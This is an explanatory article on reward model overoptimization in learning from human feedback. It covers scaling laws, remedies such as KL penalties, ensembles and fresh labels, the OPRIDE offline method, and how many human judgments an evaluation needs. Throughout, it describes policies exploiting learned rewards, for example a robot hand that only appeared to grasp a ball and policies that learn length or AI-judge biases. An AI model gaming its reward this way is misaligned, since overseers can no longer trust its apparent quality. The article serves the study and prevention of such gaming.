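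|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

Judges who compare 150 random pairs have a 74% chance of never seeing such a response, compared with 2% for judges who compare 2,000 pairs. Collecting fewer comparisons therefore makes ordinary errors larger and leaves more exploitable errors uncorrected. Gao and colleagues expect that errors on unfamiliar responses caused most of the decline they measured. Their example is a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

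### Where quality starts to fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI needed far more measurements than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used those models for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

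They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point. This is the average of $\ln(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{start}})$ over the new policy's responses, where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{start}}$ are a response's probabilities under the new and starting policies. If a policy always gives one response, which the starting policy gave 1% of the time, its divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100.

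If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the true score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the errors reduce it later. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n sampling reaches its peak at about 150 candidates. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 raises the peak by a quarter and moves it to about 1,400 candidates. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

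More labels gave higher true scores and less overoptimization, but no simple formula described how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed with the number of labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, which cost $2,600 at $1.30 each, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance, and policies gained little from them. Using four times as many labels helped a lot, but going through the same labels four times didn't. The threshold may not apply to current models, since these reward models started from GPT-3. Gao and colleagues also note that some of their other internal results conflicted on how the threshold depends on model size.

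Later work found the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained by DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. The formula had half the prediction error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

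Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the number of labels. They treat responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, the labels limit the gain to 2.5 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons, 3.3 with 10,000 and 3.9 with 100,000. Moving the policy further than the labels support adds risk without adding to the possible gain. Ten times as many labels justify an increase in $K$ of about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means roughly ten times as many candidates.

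To test the formula, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support the exact formula. The fit from 600 comparisons upward also shows no sign of a threshold at 2,000.

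The experiment differs from a real project in two ways that matter when labels are few. It used 300 comparisons per prompt, so its smallest dataset covered only two prompts, while a team with 600 labels would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts. It also used the true scores to find the best number of candidates for each reward model, while a team has to estimate that number from human labels and will usually be off by some margin. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

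### The frozen-reward test

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained new policies on frozen reward models for nine Atari games. Each model came from the best run with the full 6,800 simulated labels, but the new policies still exploited the models in three games. The same number of labels had been used to train the original policies, whose behaviour was labelled as it changed, whereas the new policies could find behaviour that had not been labelled.

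A finished reward model did not do significantly better than one that was still learning in any of the nine games. Policies still found loopholes when labelling continued. In some runs, especially those with noisy labels, the game score dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, and then new labels corrected the model. Exploitation lasted only when the reward model was frozen.

A reward model that worked for one policy may fail on the next, even for the same task. A team that wants to reuse one should set aside labels for the new policy's behaviour.

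### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It needs no extra labels, but it limits how much the policy can improve. Under a bound from Aouad and colleagues, a policy with a divergence of 0.5 from the starting policy can gain at most one standard deviation of quality, and a policy with a divergence of 2 can gain at most two.

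The penalty, though popular, may also help no more than stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not training included a penalty. The penalty did raise the learned score at any given distance, which made the policy look better than it was. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

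A second remedy lowers the reward where several reward models disagree. If three models score one response 2, 5 and 8, and a second response 4, 4.5 and 5, the first has the higher average. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves about 2.6 and 4.1, so training now favours the second. RUNE does the opposite and adds a bonus for disagreement. A team can use the bonus while gathering behaviour for people to judge, and the penalty when training the policy it will release.

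The penalty requires computing for the extra models, and it discourages good behaviour that is unfamiliar. It also doesn't protect against mistakes that all the models share. The title of a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite summarises the results: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Stopping early requires human judgments to find when the policy peaks. A team might save ten versions of the policy during training and have people compare each with the starting policy on 200 prompts. That takes 2,000 judgments, and each win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the ten versions were equally good, the highest measured win rate would exceed the true one by about 5 points on average. Picking the highest score favors upward errors, as it does when picking the best of 100 responses, so the team needs fresh judgments to measure the version it picks.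 It can use fewer judgments by testing three widely spaced versions first, then one or two near the best of them.

The last remedy is to keep some of the training labels for behaviour that appears late. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels. Their formula predicts that the final true score rises by

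$$\beta d \ln k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, four rounds would raise it from 3.4 to 4.8. They didn't test this prediction, and it assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the single one it replaces. Dividing 4,000 labels into four sets of 1,000 would violate that assumption, so each new model should train on the old labels as well. New rounds also don't reduce ordinary label noise, which the formula includes in $\alpha$.

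Few teams can label continuously. Kim and colleagues offer some theoretical support for projects that can collect labels only twice. Their method for choosing which responses to sample guarantees convergence in two rounds, under the same simplified assumptions as their other results.

### When the dataset is fixed

Sometimes a team can't collect new behaviour. A hospital may have thousands of treatment records but can't let a half-trained policy treat patients. Learning a policy from existing records alone is called offline reinforcement learning. In this setting, people can judge only recorded behaviour.

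Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, designed a method for this case that asks as few as ten questions:

1. Two reward models learn from the answers so far, and each gives rise to a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given point.
2. A program picks the two recorded clips on which the value functions conflict most. If one function rates clip A at 10 and clip B at 3, and the other rates them at 4 and 7, the answer will support one function over the other.
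3. A person compares the clips, and the process returns to step 1 until the questions run out.
4. The average of the reward models scores every recorded step.
5. The final policy trains on these scores, with less weight on the future wherever the value estimates disagree.

Step 5 protects against overoptimization. The discount factor is normally 0.99, so a step whose future appears to be worth 50 gets credit for 49.5. For the 30% of steps with the most disagreement, OPRIDE lowers the factor to 0.7, which reduces the credit to 35. This reduces the incentive to choose actions whose predicted benefits are uncertain.

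With ten simulated answers per task, OPRIDE scored highest or tied for highest on 19 of 24 robot-arm tasks. It scored well below the best competing method on some of the others, such as basketball (61.4 versus 82.7). It came first on three of six maze tasks.

On seven of the robot-arm tasks, the researchers also tested the parts separately. The averages below come from their results for each task:

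| Protection against doubtful rewards | Choice of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier method | 45.8 |
| Lower reward | Random | 46.6 |
| Lower discount | Random | 58.1 |
| Lower discount | Reward disagreement | 56.8 |
| Lower discount | OPRIDE's rule | 83.5 |

Lowering the discount helped more than lowering the reward, and choosing good questions helped most. About two-thirds of the gain from OPRIDE's rule came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. The paper reports a much larger advantage for the discount over the reward penalty, but its penalty scores are identical to those with random questions, so the fair comparison is 58.1 with 46.6.

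Ten yes/no answers carry at most ten bits, so most of the skill has to come from the recordings. Each robot-arm dataset contained 1,000 runs, 50 of which came from a noisy version of a program written to do the task. The answers only had to indicate which kind of recorded behaviour to follow. Ten answers weren't always enough. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with ten answers to 79 with 30, then hardly changed with up to 100 answers.

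### How many judgments a check takes

To check a finished policy, people compare its responses with those of the starting policy on new prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which response. If the true win rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error with $n$ independent comparisons is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. A margin of five percentage points requires 385 comparisons.

That sample is too small for a team that wants to detect a five-point improvement. If the true win rate is 55%, the measured rate will be above 55% only about half the time, and so half of all such tests would fail to rule out 50%. Detecting the improvement in 80% of tests takes about 780 comparisons. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

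| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | Cost at $1.30 each | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $6,400 | 82 hours |
| 55% | 780 | $1,000 | 13 hours |
| 60% | 194 | $250 | 3 hours |
| 70% | 47 | $60 | 47 minutes |

A team with 3,000 comparisons that needs about 780 of them to detect a rate of 55% has about 2,200 left for training. Using the human answers to correct an AI judge might reduce the labels needed for checking by a fifth. For long agent tasks, where a comparison can take eight hours, 780 comparisons would take one person three years, so a team working on such tasks can only hope to detect large improvements.

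Judges' mistakes make the difference between two policies look smaller than it is. If the new policy is better on 60% of prompts and judges are right 75% of the time, they will prefer it on only 55%. The team then needs 780 comparisons to detect the difference, instead of the 194 it would need with perfect judges.

The comparisons also have to be independent. Asking five people about each of 77 prompts gives 385 answers, but the five answers to one prompt tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 385 answers carry as much information as 175 independent ones, and the margin of error is 7.4 points instead of 5. Using 385 different prompts and spreading them over many judges is better.

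### Keeping the checking labels separate

The best of 100 responses looked twice as good as it was because the same reward model both chose it and scored it. A second model with independent errors would give it the right value on average. Human judgments can provide this check only if they weren't used to make the choice. If the reward model was trained on them, the policy has already learned to satisfy them, including any mistakes. Using them to choose between saved versions of the policy also biases the result.

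The prompts should also be new, because a policy may have learned a good answer to a particular question without improving in general. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A team can later add the evaluation labels to the training set for its next policy, as long as it collects new labels to check that policy.

New labels don't help if the people who give them can be fooled in the same way the original judges were. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. New judges who saw it from the same camera angle would also have approved. The final judgments should be made more carefully than the training labels, for example by adding a second camera angle, allowing more time or having the judge run the code. Even a few dozen of these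 judgments can reveal a problem that thousands of quicker ones missed.

When the result is poor, Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes. The reward model may not fit the labels, the policy may fail to maximise the learned reward, the annotators may have made mistakes, or they may want something different from the intended goal. The table adds the failures that arise during training:

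| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score rises while the human win rate falls | Overoptimization | Return to an earlier version and label the new behaviour |
| Learned score barely rises | The learning algorithm or exploration is failing | Add demonstrations or fix the training; more comparisons won't help |
| Learned score rises and the win rate stays at 50% | The reward model has learned little of value | Measure its accuracy on held-out pairs |
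| Reward model is accurate on old pairs but not on new ones | Poor coverage | Label the current policy's behaviour |
| Responses keep getting longer or stop mid-sentence | The reward model rewards length or style | Collect pairs in which the shorter response is better |
| AI judges prefer the new policy and people don't | The policy has learned the AI judge's bias | Rely on the human sample |
| The policy repeats one safe or pointless action | Annotators rewarded effort or caution | Rewrite the instructions and relabel those clips |

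### Annotators that never make mistakes

Most evidence for label-saving methods comes from simulated annotators. They make large experiments affordable and let researchers measure success exactly, but many of them always pick the behaviour with the higher true reward. Results like those OPRIDE gets from ten questions might not hold with real people, who sometimes answer wrongly. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%.

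Random mistakes are the easiest kind to simulate. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, and the peak gain still followed nearly the same curve. The 2021 benchmark B-Pref simulates annotators who make human-like errors, so a method that works only with perfect answers should do badly on it.

People's judgments also differ from the true reward in ways that a simulated annotator doesn't reproduce, even with random errors added. In the game Q\*bert, a player earns points by covering tiles. The reward model trained on contractors' labels couldn't tell short clips with one covered tile from those with two, but the model trained on simulated labels could. Over 1,000 steps, both models matched the game score well, so the difference did little harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors' dislike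 of dying led to a learned reward that failed.

### When the labels hardly matter

In experiments on fixed datasets, a method could also score well without having learned anything from its labels. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learning can produce good policies even with wrong rewards. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions because they can't test other actions. If most of the recordings show competent behaviour, staying close to them is enough to produce a good policy.

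The OPRIDE experiments included a check for this. The researchers trained policies on rewards of zero, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table compares them with methods that received ten correct answers:

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Best earlier method | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee cup | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
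| Disassembling | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammering | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Pushing | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Pushing around a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The coffee and sweeping tasks are good tests of the labels, because policies trained on wrong rewards did badly on them. Soccer is a poor test, because a policy trained to do the opposite of the task scored almost as well as OPRIDE. Every earlier method, given ten correct answers, did worse on disassembling, hammering and pushing than a policy trained with no reward. A reward model fitted to very few labels can apparently make a policy depart from the behavior in good recordings.

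The table's zero-reward score of 57.5 on the pushing task needs confirmation. With a reward of zero, the offline algorithm in these tests should do little more than imitate the recordings, but imitation scores only 1.2 on that task elsewhere in the paper. Even so, a zero-reward run needs no labels, and any study of ways to save labels on recorded data ought to include one.

### Recent tests with real people

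OPRIDE was also tested with 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per game for five Atari games. It beat the earlier methods in all five, scoring 257 in Breakout against 154 for the next best, and 17.8 in Pong against 15.3. This is better evidence than another simulation, because the people judged real clips and made real mistakes. But 15 people making 50 comparisons each could supply up to 750 labels per game, so the test is weak evidence about learning from ten. It also had no matching run with simulated answers to show how much the human errors lowered the scores.

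Other recent evidence from people is also narrow. The 2026 study by Merker and colleagues had only 12 participants. Banerjee and colleagues used existing human comparisons, so nobody judged the trained policies' own responses during training.

In a direct test on short clips, 20 people could each answer 100 questions chosen by a new method and 100 chosen at random. At four seconds per answer, the labelling would take less than five hours in total. Each person's answers could train two policies, one from each set of questions, and comparing the 20 pairs would show whether the method keeps its advantage despite ordinary human error.
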